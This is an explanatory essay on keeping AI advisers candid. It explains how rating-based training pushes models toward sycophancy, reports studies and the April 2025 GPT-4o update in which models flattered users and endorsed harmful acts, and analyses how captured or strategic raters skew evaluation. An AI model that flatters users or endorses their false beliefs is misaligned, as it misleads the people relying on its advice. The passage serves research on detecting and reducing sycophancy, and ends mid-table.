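# Keeping AI Advisers Candid with Evaluation Signals That No Single Principal Controls

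## Why an adviser's evaluator matters, and what it means to control one

An AI adviser is an AI system, today usually a large language model, that a person or an institution consults before making decisions. Its developer trains it partly through evaluation, in which people score its answers and training makes the high-scoring kinds more frequent. Whoever does the scoring therefore influences the adviser's later answers. This becomes a problem when the scorer also receives the advice, because people tend to score agreement well. The likely result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when doing so makes the answers less accurate. One proposed remedy is to have several other parties do the scoring, none of whom controls the outcome alone.

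Suppose an AI adviser briefs a prime minister every morning, and the prime minister scores each briefing from 1 to 10 before the first meeting. The developer retrains the adviser on these scores once a month. The prime minister believes that a planned railway will pay for itself within ten years, but fares will probably cover only about half the cost, according to the transport ministry's own files. One draft briefing opens with that finding and gets a 4. Although nobody has asked for flattery, another draft praises the plan's ambition, leaves the finding until the ninth paragraph, and gets an 8.

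The monthly retraining on one politician's scores is invented, but other parts of the example exist in Britain. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) reports that language models already summarize ministers' briefings. LBC's *Andy Burnham cracks ChatGPT joke during PMQs after aide spotted using AI* reports that a speechwriter for Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked ChatGPT for comments on a draft speech. Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026) reports that Peter Kyle used ChatGPT for policy advice as technology secretary, but that his successor, Liz Kendall, does not use chatbots for ministerial work.

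In this example the prime minister is the principal, meaning the person or body that an adviser serves and that can normally reward, retrain or dismiss it. The prime minister needs a candor signal, which the scores from 1 to 10 don't provide. A candor signal is a score for how closely advice follows the evidence, whether or not the advice is welcome, and a developer can use it to train or select an adviser.

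### How approval turns into agreement

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual training procedure. The company starts with a model that already predicts text, fine-tunes it on good sample answers, and then has it respond to prompts. It rates each response and updates the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely. The rating is the reward, the number that training pushes an AI system to increase. Because people cannot judge every response, developers commonly train a second model on a set of human judgments and use it to compute the reward, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

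The human judgments often take the form of comparisons between two answers. (Scores out of ten can serve the same purpose, since the higher-scored of two briefings counts as the preferred one.) Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers answer *a* to answer *b* depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b))

A gap of 1 corresponds to a rater who picks answer *a* about 73 times in 100.

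Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what training does with such a reward. In their idealized setting, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Here r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training. Let A equal 1 if an answer endorses the user's view and 0 if it does not. Then

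change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

where Z is the average of e^(βr) over the answers that the system gave before this training, and the covariance runs over the same answers. Agreement with a false belief rises exactly when the agreeing answers tend to carry the larger weights e^(βr). Under light training the condition becomes a comparison of two averages: agreement grows if the average agreeing answer earns more reward than the average correcting one.

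The railway gives a worked case. Suppose that the adviser, before any retraining, endorses the prime minister's belief in 30% of its drafts. Every endorsing draft earns a reward of 1, every correcting draft earns 0, and β is 1. The average of e^(βr) is then 2.72 among endorsing drafts and 1 among correcting drafts, and Z is 0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.52. The change is 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.72 − 1) / 1.52, or about 0.24. The adviser now endorses the belief in 54% of drafts. Other assumptions give other results:

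| How often the rater prefers the agreeing draft | Reward gap | Training strength β | Agreement after training (30% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | +1 | 1 | 54% |
| 73% | +1 | 2 | 76% |
| 55% | +0.2 | 5 | 54% |
| 50% | 0 | any | 30% |
| 27% | −1 | 1 | 14% |

If the developer trains five times as hard, a prime minister who prefers agreement only 55 times in 100 ends up with the same adviser as one who strongly prefers it. A rater who prefers correction cuts agreement by more than half. Training also changes an adviser less if it rarely endorses the belief at the start. If it began by endorsing the belief in 2% of drafts, the first row would end at about 5%.

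Shapira and colleagues show that a few correcting answers with very high rewards can reverse the drift toward agreement when training is strong, even if the average reward favors agreement. To see how often real reward models favor agreement, they took factual quiz questions to which a user had attached a wrong belief. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. The average reward favored agreement on roughly 30–40% of the questions and correction on the rest. As the theory predicts, selecting the highest-reward answer from larger batches raised sycophancy where the average favored agreement and lowered it where the average favored correction. However, the agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions, so differences in style may explain part of the gap, and quiz questions are very different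 from policy advice.

It is less certain why raters favor agreement. Shapira and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that raters tend to prefer responses that match the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. Shapira and colleagues add a second possible explanation, self-agreement, in which a rater who shares the user's mistake marks the correction down. If self-agreement accounts for much of the bias, the bias should be worst where the person who asks the question also rates the answer. The paper conjectures this without testing it, but the prime minister's morning scores fit the description exactly. By the same reasoning, having loyal party staff who also believe in the railway do the scoring would change little.

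### Evidence from users and from a deployed system

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much AI systems affirm people and how people rate that affirmation. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts such as deception. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit cases and endorsed 47% of the potentially harmful acts.

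The team then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma and read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight turns. Affirming replies left people more convinced they were right, by 25% in the live chats and by up to 62% in the imagined dilemmas. They also left people 10% to 28% less willing to repair the relationship. Participants still rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted the model more, and they often described it as "objective" or "fair".

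The rating difference matters for the prime minister because a higher score for the affirming reply produces a positive reward gap in the calculation above, although Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on these ratings. The finding may not apply to government, since the participants were Americans discussing private conflicts, while a prime minister has officials and rivals who will quickly contradict a flattering briefing. The experiments also had no neutral reply, so they compared affirmation only with outright disapproval.

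A deployed system showed something similar in April 2025. On April 24 and 25, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. According to OpenAI, this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and started a full rollback on April 28.

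Before the release, some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users' response and later called that decision wrong. This account is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake, and it does not show how much each change contributed.

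More recent work disputes how much of the problem comes from ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compared training stages of three openly documented model families, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, and concluded that sycophancy arises mainly in the early text-prediction stage and in fine-tuning on sample answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three collections of human preferences and found that preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The evidence on early training also conflicts. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one earlier study found sycophancy in models trained only to predict text, but that the finding did not replicate on OpenAI's models.

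These results count against the simple view that ratings create sycophancy. They seem less damaging to the concern about a single powerful principal, whose scores may be far more one-sided than those of a pool of hired annotators. They also make any remedy harder. If an adviser already endorses false beliefs 30% of the time, an evaluator with no bias in either direction leaves it at 30%, as the fourth row of the table shows, so a candor signal has to reward correction.

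### Capture, and where it can happen

Suppose the prime minister agrees to let someone else produce the morning scores. The new evaluator will have interests too. Capture occurs when an interested party gains enough influence over an evaluation to make it serve that party. It requires no bribe or bad intention. The prime minister had captured the original evaluation simply by being the only rater. A capture point is a step in producing or using a signal at which one party can skew the result. The railway briefing has six capture points.

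1. Who rates. If the prime minister's office appoints the raters, it can choose believers in the railway. It can also let the contracts of difficult raters lapse.
2. What raters are asked and shown. "Was this briefing useful?" invites a different score from "Did this briefing state the expected fare income correctly?" An office that withholds the transport ministry's files leaves raters unable to answer the better question.
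3. How ratings are weighted. A panel of critics matters little if its scores make up a tenth of the total. In the GPT-4o case, a new user-feedback signal and other changes together diluted the signal that had worked, although no hostile party was involved.
4. What counts as candor. A scoring guide might reward a blunt tone, which an adviser can supply while staying silent about the fares. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. Somebody must then decide which of the prime minister's beliefs are false.
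5. How the score becomes reward. Suppose that an honest panel gives correcting drafts a one-point advantage, the exact opposite of the prime minister's preference. If the developer adds the two together but counts the panel at half strength, a gap of half a point in favor of agreement remains, and training at β = 1 still raises agreement from 30% to about 41%.
6. Who can ignore the signal or switch it off. OpenAI's testers gave a usable warning and the company released the update anyway. A prime minister can cancel the retraining or consult a different chatbot.

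Moving the ratings to an outside panel deals with the first of these steps and may leave the other five where they were.

### Three ways to make the evaluator plural

The most direct design has several constituencies score the same briefing. A constituency is a group of raters with its own interests and sources of information. The national audit office, the opposition's research staff and an association of regional governments might each score the railway briefing, and a formula called an aggregation rule would combine their ratings into one score. Having many raters is not enough to meet this definition. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the rollback, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but a user who presses thumbs-up, like the prime minister, is normally judging an answer to their own question.

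Another design uses a bridging score, which rises when people who usually disagree both approve, but hardly rises when only one side does. Community Notes, the system through which users of the social network X add context to posts, uses such a score. Praise from governing party members would barely raise the score of the prime minister's adviser unless opposition members also found the briefing fair. The score measures acceptance across a divide, which may not track accuracy. If both parties have promised the same railway, for example, both may approve of a briefing that overstates its benefits.

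The remaining design relies on outsiders with a motive to find fault. A rival party would read the briefing for omissions, or an auditor would earn a fee for each confirmed error, and the adviser would lose reward for the faults they found. These critics would have good reason to check even the ninth paragraph, but little reason to report that a briefing was sound, so the design also needs someone to decide which complaints are valid.

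The case for plural evaluation rests on several claims, and some may hold where others fail. One claim is that anyone who wants to control the evaluation must corrupt more parties. The prime minister might win over the audit office and still face the regional governments. This holds only to the extent that the parties must be pressured separately. If they all depend on the same treasury grant, a threat to cut it would put pressure on all of them.

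One statistical argument for using many raters is that their errors cancel. One rater may have misread the fare forecast and another may have been in a bad mood, but averaging reduces the effect of such accidents. With 25 independent ratings, the typical error of the average is a fifth of a single rater's. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that everyone shares. If every constituency relies on the same optimistic forecast, the average of 25 ratings will still include that mistake, but will appear more reliable than a single rating.

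Opponents may also expose each other's errors and omissions. A regional government that will lose its bus subsidy to the railway has a reason to find the fare figures, and the railway's supporters have a reason to check the government's arithmetic. The raters' partiality is useful here because it motivates them to look for evidence. This assumes that each side can see the evidence and that someone will act on what it finds.

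Outside raters, however, usually know less than the principal does. The prime minister may have seen a confidential offer from a foreign investor that makes the railway viable, in which case the agreeable draft was the accurate one and the panel will mark it down. Raters who lack the facts may judge a draft by its tone or by whether its conclusion suits them. Giving them access to confidential material increases the risk of leaks.

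Raters from different constituencies also disagree. In the Bradley–Terry calculation, if the constituencies split evenly between the two drafts, the reward gap is zero and the adviser keeps endorsing the belief as often as before. The developer can collect more ratings or train harder, but neither helps if the split reflects a real conflict between the constituencies' interests.

Finally, whoever combines the ratings gains power. Somebody must choose the aggregation rule, set the weights, and decide what to do when a constituency refuses to take part or appears to be rating in bad faith. If a small unit in the cabinet office does this work, a prime minister needs to persuade only that unit to control the combined rating, even if winning over the auditors, the opposition and the regions would have been impossible.

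## Several rating groups: what happens when one is captured

Suppose five constituencies take over the scoring of the prime minister's briefings. They receive two memos about the railway, a candid one that opens with the finding on fares and a flattering one that leaves it until the end. Every group scores the candid memo three points higher on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Audit office | Regional governments | Opposition staff | Passengers' association | Business federation |
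|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid memo | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Flattering memo | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

An aggregation rule turns each row into one number. The mean is the average of the five scores, and the median is the middle score when they are sorted. The minimum is the lowest score, so a memo does well under this rule only if every group approves.

The prime minister now captures the business federation with construction contracts, then the regional governments with the promise of a treasury grant, and finally the audit office by appointing a new head. Each captured group gives the candid memo 0 and the flattering memo 10. Each cell below shows the candid memo's combined score, then the flattering memo's.

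| Groups captured | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 and 4.2 | 7 and 4 | 6 and 3 |
| One | 5.6 and 5.2 | 7 and 4 | 0 and 3 |
| Two | 4.0 and 6.2 | 6 and 4 | 0 and 3 |
| Three | 2.6 and 7.4 | 0 and 10 | 0 and 3 |

If the groups' ratings are combined by taking the mean, the candid memo still scores higher after one group is captured, but not after two. With the median, it still scores higher after two captures, but not after three. With the minimum, it no longer scores higher once a single group is captured.

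With the mean, the result depends on how strongly the honest groups prefer candor. If the prime minister controls *m* of *k* groups and the honest ones prefer the candid memo by *g* points, the candid memo leads only when (*k* − *m*) × *g* exceeds 10 × *m*. With five groups, one of them captured, a three-point preference gives the candid memo a lead of 12 points to 10. A two-point preference gives it only 8 points to 10, so one captured group is enough to make it lose. The median avoids this weakness because a captured group's score affects it only by being above or below the middle.

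Even when the mean still favors the candid memo, training on it may do little to correct the adviser. This example uses the training formula from the previous section, with an adviser that writes the flattering memo 30% of the time, the difference between the combined scores as the reward gap, and a training strength β of 0.5. With no capture, both the mean and the median cut flattery to about 9%. After one capture, the median still gives 9%, but the mean gives 26%, which is almost no correction. After two captures, the median gives 14% and the mean 56%. After three, the median does worse than the mean, with flattery at 98% compared with 83%, because the captured groups are now a majority and determine the median regardless of how the two honest groups rate the memos.

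Under the minimum, each group has a veto. A captured group can pull the candid memo's score down to 0, but it cannot raise the flattering memo's score by giving it a 10. This would be useful if the signal were used to decide whether to take some risky action, because a captured group could block the action but not force it through. It is much less useful for an adviser, because the prime minister needs only to make candid drafts score worse than flattering ones, and one veto does that. An honest group with a grudge has the same power. For example, the opposition's staff could give 0 to every memo that credits the government with anything.

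All three rules also assume a fixed list of groups. If the prime minister's office can accredit new ones, it can add six friendly associations to the original five and control the median without capturing any of the original groups.

### How much five ratings are worth

Averaging reduces independent mistakes but not shared ones, and the difference can be calculated. If each of *n* ratings has variance *s*² and every pair of ratings has correlation *r*, then

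variance of the mean = *s*² × (1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × *r*)

The first term shrinks as the number of raters grows. The second term approaches *s*² × *r*, and no number of extra raters will remove it. Dividing *s*² by this variance gives the effective number of raters, which is the number of independent ratings that would be equally informative:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Five groups correlated at 0.5 provide as much information as 5/3, or about 1.7, independent groups. If a typical rating is off by 2 points, the average of five independent ratings is off by about 0.9, while the average of these five is off by about 1.5. Even a thousand groups with that correlation would provide no more information than two independent groups.

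The rule for combining ratings also affects noise. If errors are independent and normally distributed, the median of five ratings is about as precise as the mean of three and a half, a modest loss of precision in exchange for resistance to capture. If each rating is typically off by 2 points, the minimum of five falls on average 2.3 points below the score the raters would give without error. This shortfall grows with the spread of the ratings. The minimum therefore favors bland memos over those that provoke honest disagreement, and candid memos probably provoke more disagreement.

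The five groups could make the same errors because they have all read the same newspaper investigation of the railway, or because they share a funder and so have a common reason to lean one way. If three of the five depend on the same treasury grant, a single threat to withdraw it could be enough to skew the median rating.

Working conditions are a less obvious source of correlation between raters. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue that annotators who work for the same vendor, under the same pressure and with the same distressing material, may drift in the same direction. They calculate that 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each cluster, would count as about 48 independent raters. The correlation is an assumption, and they note that nobody has directly measured it among RLHF annotators. They also distinguish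 correlation from shared bias. If strain affects a fifth of all annotations and makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain kind of answer, the overall preference moves by 3 points, however many raters the developer hires and even if their remaining errors are independent.

There is some evidence that rater error has a direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that annotators were systematically inconsistent in two RLHF datasets. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Noise is therefore a concern, but so is capture, because whoever decides which raters are too inconsistent to count can change nearly a fifth of the verdicts without altering any ratings.

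The groups might also use the same AI assistant to read the briefings. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) cites a result by Bastani and Cachon that paying human labelers for accuracy can become prohibitively expensive as AI improves, because labelers can copy near-perfect suggestions and still get paid. If all five groups copied one model, their five ratings would give no more information than one rating.

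Giving each group a different company's model may not help much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge the logical relation between sentences in 1,000 pairs, each labeled by 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar skill would almost never be unanimously wrong. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel or better. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even with access to the correct answers. Kohli's comparison figures for human annotators are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, which suggests that people's mistakes are more varied, but these were ordinary annotators, not organizations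 with opposed interests.

Newer models appear to share more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an error correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers. Each model was right more than 90% of the time, but the three counted as only about 1.4 independent judges. Models from different companies were about as correlated as models from the same company. A panel of ten smaller, openly available models counted as 3.5 independent judges, but those models were individually much less accurate.

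Adding five of the smaller models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of GPT, Claude and Grok. Independence makes a panel's agreement more informative only to the extent that its members are well informed. A developer who recruited an ill-informed constituency for variety could easily make the signal worse.

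Low correlation between judges is also weak evidence that a panel is free of capture. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in a smaller group of judges, the measured correlation could fall while majority decisions became less reliable. A captured group would probably have the same effect. The business federation that scores 0 where everyone else scores 7 makes the panel look more diverse. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking judges against a small set of trusted examples and using the results to choose the voting rule. For a disputed railway forecast, somebody must decide which answers belong in the trusted set, which gives the prime minister a reason to capture that person.

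### Groups that exaggerate

A group that nobody has captured may still misreport. The passengers' association thinks the candid memo deserves a 6 and wants the combined score to be 6. Under the mean, its honest rating produces 7.2, but a rating of 0 produces exactly 6.0. The 0 is a strategic rating, meaning one given to move the outcome rather than to report the rater's judgment. Under the median, the association gains nothing by giving a 0, because the combined score is 7 either way.

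An aggregation rule is strategyproof if no rater can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) asked whether training on comparisons from several people can have this property. In their model, each of *k* labelers compares *n* pairs of answers and values each answer by a weighted sum of its known features, such as length or optimism. Choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. A strategic labeler may choose as if it had different weights, and the developer wants the system that satisfies the labelers best on average.

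Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two existing methods are open to manipulation. One maximizes a cautious estimate of average satisfaction. The other, MaxMin-RLHF, maximizes the satisfaction of the least satisfied labeler, much like the minimum rule above. In a railway version of their example for the averaging method, the business federation cares only about construction detail and the passengers' association only about fare detail. Briefing A contains half a unit of each, while briefing B contains three quarters of a unit of construction detail and nothing on fares. With honest reports, A is worth 0.5 to each group, for a total of 1, and B is worth 0.75 in total. The federation then claims to dislike fare detail as strongly as it likes construction detail. Its reported value for A drops to 0, so A's total falls to 0.5, below B's 0.75. The developer therefore trains the adviser to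 write B, which raises the federation's real benefit from 0.5 to 0.75.

In the worst case, the damage is far greater. With plenty of data, one strategic labeler among *k* can push average satisfaction under the averaging method almost to zero when nearly the maximum was available. The proof uses a labeler who disagrees strongly with everyone else and exaggerates a preference about a feature that matters to nobody. In the railway example, a group could insist on a particular order of annexes when the only drafts with that order leave out the fares. The other groups truthfully report that they don't care about the order, so their reports don't offset the demand.

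Without further assumptions, any method that prevents all such manipulation (a "strategyproof" method) achieves in the worst case at most 1/*k* of the best possible average satisfaction across *k* groups, which for five groups is 20%. More data doesn't raise this limit. Kleine Buening and colleagues derive it from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about elections. As they apply it, a strategyproof method must either always choose between the same two options or follow one fixed labeler, in which case the prime minister again has only one party to win over.

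This lower limit applies to labelers' satisfaction with the adviser, which can differ from its accuracy. It is also a worst case, in which the other labelers want the opposite of what the favored one wants. Groups that mostly want true fare figures would lose less. If groups want different things from the briefing, the theorem gives a reason to expect some loss from any rule that removes every incentive to exaggerate.

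Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a remedy based on the median. The developer estimates each labeler's weights separately, with a range of uncertainty around each, and then takes the median weight across labelers for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, many medians are possible, and the developer chooses the adviser with the best worst-case performance across them. A labeler's possible gain from lying then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons cut the gain in half. The comparisons have to cover the whole range of possible advisers well, because a lie could steer training toward any of them.

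The guarantee also assumes that the developer can adjust each feature without affecting the others. This seems doubtful for candor. A briefing cannot report that fares will cover half the cost and also endorse the belief that the railway will pay for itself, so two of its most important features cannot be adjusted independently. The size of the panel also matters. One part of the method's shortfall from the best average satisfaction shrinks only as 1/√*k*, where *k* is the number of groups, and a panel of five is small. Another part grows with *k*, so keeping it level when the number of groups doubles takes four times as many comparisons from each group.

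A strategyproof rule also offers only limited protection against capture. It guarantees that a labeler acting alone does best by reporting its real preferences. But a business federation that now depends on government contracts may really prefer the flattering memo, and if it does, the rule works as intended when the federation reports that preference. The guarantee also doesn't cover labelers who coordinate. The median limits a captured minority's influence, but as the memo example showed, it doesn't protect against a captured majority.

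Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, found a less restrictive method in a related model. They also assume that people value answers by weighted features, but they don't estimate the weights, and they suppose that the developer knows which questions the system will face. For each question, participants say only which of two answers they prefer, and the developer decides by a vote. This procedure is strategyproof because nobody can exaggerate how strongly they prefer an answer. Picking one participant at random and following that person's choice is also strategyproof. The random method can lose an arbitrarily large share of the achievable welfare when a small group cares intensely and the majority mildly prefers the opposite. On real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and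 chatbot answers, the loss was limited because people's preferences did not follow that pattern.

Ordinary RLHF is close to this. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that training on pooled comparisons has the same effect, on average, as answering each question by choosing a labeler at random and copying their choice. If labelers always chose the answer they truly preferred, the procedure would be strategyproof. Comparisons could therefore protect the panel better than scores out of ten. With one comparison per group, the candid memo still wins 3 to 2 after two groups are captured, but averaging the scores has already failed by then.

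However, the margin depends on honest raters being consistent. Suppose each honest group picks the candid memo 73% of the time, as a reward gap of 1 implies, while captured groups never pick it. Captured groups can be perfectly consistent because they don't have to read the memos. After two captures, the candid memo wins only 44% of the pooled comparisons, and training begins to favor flattery.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic once they understand the aggregation rule. A developer might therefore want to keep the rule secret, but that would also hide it from anyone checking for capture. In the procedures that Wojtowicz and colleagues study, participants have no reason to lie even if they know the weights, as long as the weights do not depend on their reports. Someone must still set the weights, and Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge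 that such choices "concentrate power in whoever sets them". They add that ordinary RLHF already involves a similar choice about who joins the pool of labelers.

### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

A different approach pays raters so that honesty is profitable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses strategyproof RLHF alongside peer prediction, a family of methods that score each report against other people's reports when nobody can check the truth directly. This is attractive for a candor signal because there is no answer key for the prime minister to capture.

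The best-known version is the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than respondents predicted:

information score = log(actual share giving the answer / typical predicted share)

A second score rewards accurate predictions. Suppose that 40% of a large group of officials privately expect the railway to lose money, but the typical prediction is that only 25% will say so. Those who say so earn log(0.40/0.25), or +0.47. The other 60% were predicted to be 75%, so they earn log(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. The method works because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Officials who doubt the railway expect more doubters than their colleagues do, so the typical prediction is too low. Under the theory's assumptions, including a large population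 and common starting beliefs, each official does best by answering honestly if everyone else does.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used this score as the reward for a language model, SmolLM3-3B. They wrote 1,000 true/false questions, each with a statement in which the user pushes an opinion. For each training question, the model produced 64 responses, each containing an answer and a predicted percentage of people who would answer "true". These responses served as the respondents, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The reward used no correct answers or human ratings.

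On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user's statement was present fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy with the statement present rose from 80% to 93%. Training on the correct answers instead of the truth serum gave a similar result, with 5% of answers changing. A simpler method, fine-tuning the model on labeled examples, reached 1% with about an eightieth of the computation, so the truth serum's main advantage is that it doesn't need labels.

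The result is not yet robust. Mytsyk and colleagues ran each configuration only once. On the same true/false questions, three of the four other small models they tried showed no significant improvement, although all five models held their positions somewhat longer in a separate test with repeated user pushback. When they rewarded the information score alone, the model eventually gave the same answer to every question. Such a model never changes its answer under pressure, but it is right only about half the time. Mathematically, a model that always reports the opposite of its belief can also receive as much reward as an honest one. Rewarding only the prediction score reduced sycophancy nearly as much as the full reward did, and Mytsyk and colleagues could not explain why.

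The 64 responses don't represent several constituencies, because they all come from one model with the same training and prompt, and differ only because the model picks its words partly at random. Their common tendency is the model's own belief. The reward removes the user's influence but leaves that belief in place, and Mytsyk and colleagues say that a model with wrong beliefs would keep its errors. Suppose an adviser has learned from years of optimistic transport reporting to say, wrongly, that railways like this one pay for themselves, and says so in 70% of its samples when nobody is pressing it. A majority of 64 samples will then be wrong more than 99 times in 100. Taking more samples estimates the adviser's belief more precisely but doesn't add information about fares, as an audit office that had read the transport ministry's files would.

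Using the truth serum with real constituencies would make capture a problem again. Mytsyk and colleagues note that a bloc repeating the user's view can make that view look surprisingly common, and be rewarded for it, if raters' predictions describe an honest population. In the railway case, if raters expected 25% of their colleagues to praise the plan and a secretly captured bloc raised the share to 50%, praise would earn +0.69. The bloc would lose this advantage once the other raters learned to predict its answers, so the method rewards capture most while it is secret.

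Opposed groups are also unlikely to start from common beliefs, and five organizations don't make a large population unless each supplies many separate raters. A version called Robust Bayesian Truth Serum has a guarantee that holds for groups as small as three. Mytsyk and colleagues tested two forms of it as a training reward, and neither significantly reduced sycophancy.

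## Community Notes: how agreement between opponents becomes a score

The mean, the median and the minimum don't account for who usually agrees with whom. If the opposition's staff and the business federation have disagreed about every earlier briefing, their joint approval of a new one is probably more informative to a developer than approval from two groups that always vote together. A bridging score uses these patterns of agreement. Community Notes is the best-documented example. X publishes the ratings and the scoring code, so outside researchers can rerun the calculation.

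Suppose the prime minister posts on X that the railway will pay for itself within ten years. A user who has signed up as a contributor proposes a note under the post: "The transport ministry expects fares to cover about half the cost." Other contributors rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". Its status is "needs more ratings" until it has at least five ratings and a clearly high or low score. If the score is high, X then displays the note publicly under the post. X recalculates the score as new ratings arrive, so a displayed note can disappear again. X says its staff cannot edit notes, although the company controls the scoring code.

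Twitter, as X was then called, began testing Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. At first, it displayed a note when at least 84% of the note's ratings were "helpful", so a large group with one viewpoint could get its notes displayed without anyone else's approval. On February 28, 2022, Twitter replaced this rule with the bridging algorithm that its researchers describe in *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022). Meta now uses the same kind of algorithm, and TikTok and Google have started similar programs.

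### How the algorithm separates viewpoint from quality

The algorithm records "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It then searches for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings through one equation:

predicted rating = global average + rater leniency + note score + rater position × note position

The global average accounts for contributors' general tendency to call notes helpful. Rater leniency accounts for how generous or strict each rater is, so approval from someone who approves of nearly everything adds little to a note's score. The rater position represents a rater's viewpoint, and the note position represents the viewpoint a note appeals to. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides, so it accounts for the approval or disapproval already predicted by the rater's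 viewpoint. The note score captures the approval that remains, and X compares this score with the display threshold.

Community Notes infers each contributor's position from their ratings, without asking how they vote. The more alike two raters have judged the same notes, the closer their positions. One side has positive values and the other negative, but which side is positive is arbitrary.

To fit the equation, a computer starts from rough guesses and repeatedly adjusts every number to make this total smaller:

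sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + penalties

The penalties discourage extreme values, a technique called regularization. The penalty on each value is its square multiplied by 0.15 for the global average, leniencies and note scores, and by 0.03 for positions. A note score is thus penalized five times as much as a note position of the same size. As a result, the algorithm attributes ratings to viewpoint as far as it can, and raises the note score only for approval that viewpoint does not explain.

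In the 2022 version, Twitter ran this calculation twice. After the first run, it removed raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time, along with contributors who had written too many unhelpful notes. These filters removed about half the raters and half the ratings. Twitter then refitted the equation, displayed notes that scored at least 0.40, and labeled notes "not helpful" if they scored −0.08 or less. Wojcik and colleagues wanted a strict standard because they thought displaying bad notes would do more damage than missing good ones. X has since added further models and safeguards, but 0.40 is still the typical threshold.

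### A worked example

This example ignores rater leniency and the penalties. Ninety contributors who usually side with the opposition have position +0.5, and all of them rate the fares note 1. Ten who usually side with the government have position −0.5, and all of them rate it 0. The plain average is 0.9, so Twitter's original rule would have displayed the note.

The bridging algorithm in effect draws a straight line through the ratings, with rater position on the horizontal axis. The line is at 1 for raters at +0.5 and at 0 for raters at −0.5, so it predicts a rating of 0.5 for a rater at zero, who leans neither way. That predicted rating equals the global average plus the note score. If the global average is 0.4, the note score is only 0.1, and the note stays hidden.

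Another contributor writes a note pointing out that the photograph in the prime minister's post shows a railway in a different country. All one hundred raters give this note a 1. The line is now flat, with a height of 1 at position zero. The note score is 0.6, so X displays the note.

| Ratings | Plain average | Height at position zero | Note score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 opposition raters give 1, 10 government raters give 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
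| 900 opposition raters give 1, 10 government raters give 0 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
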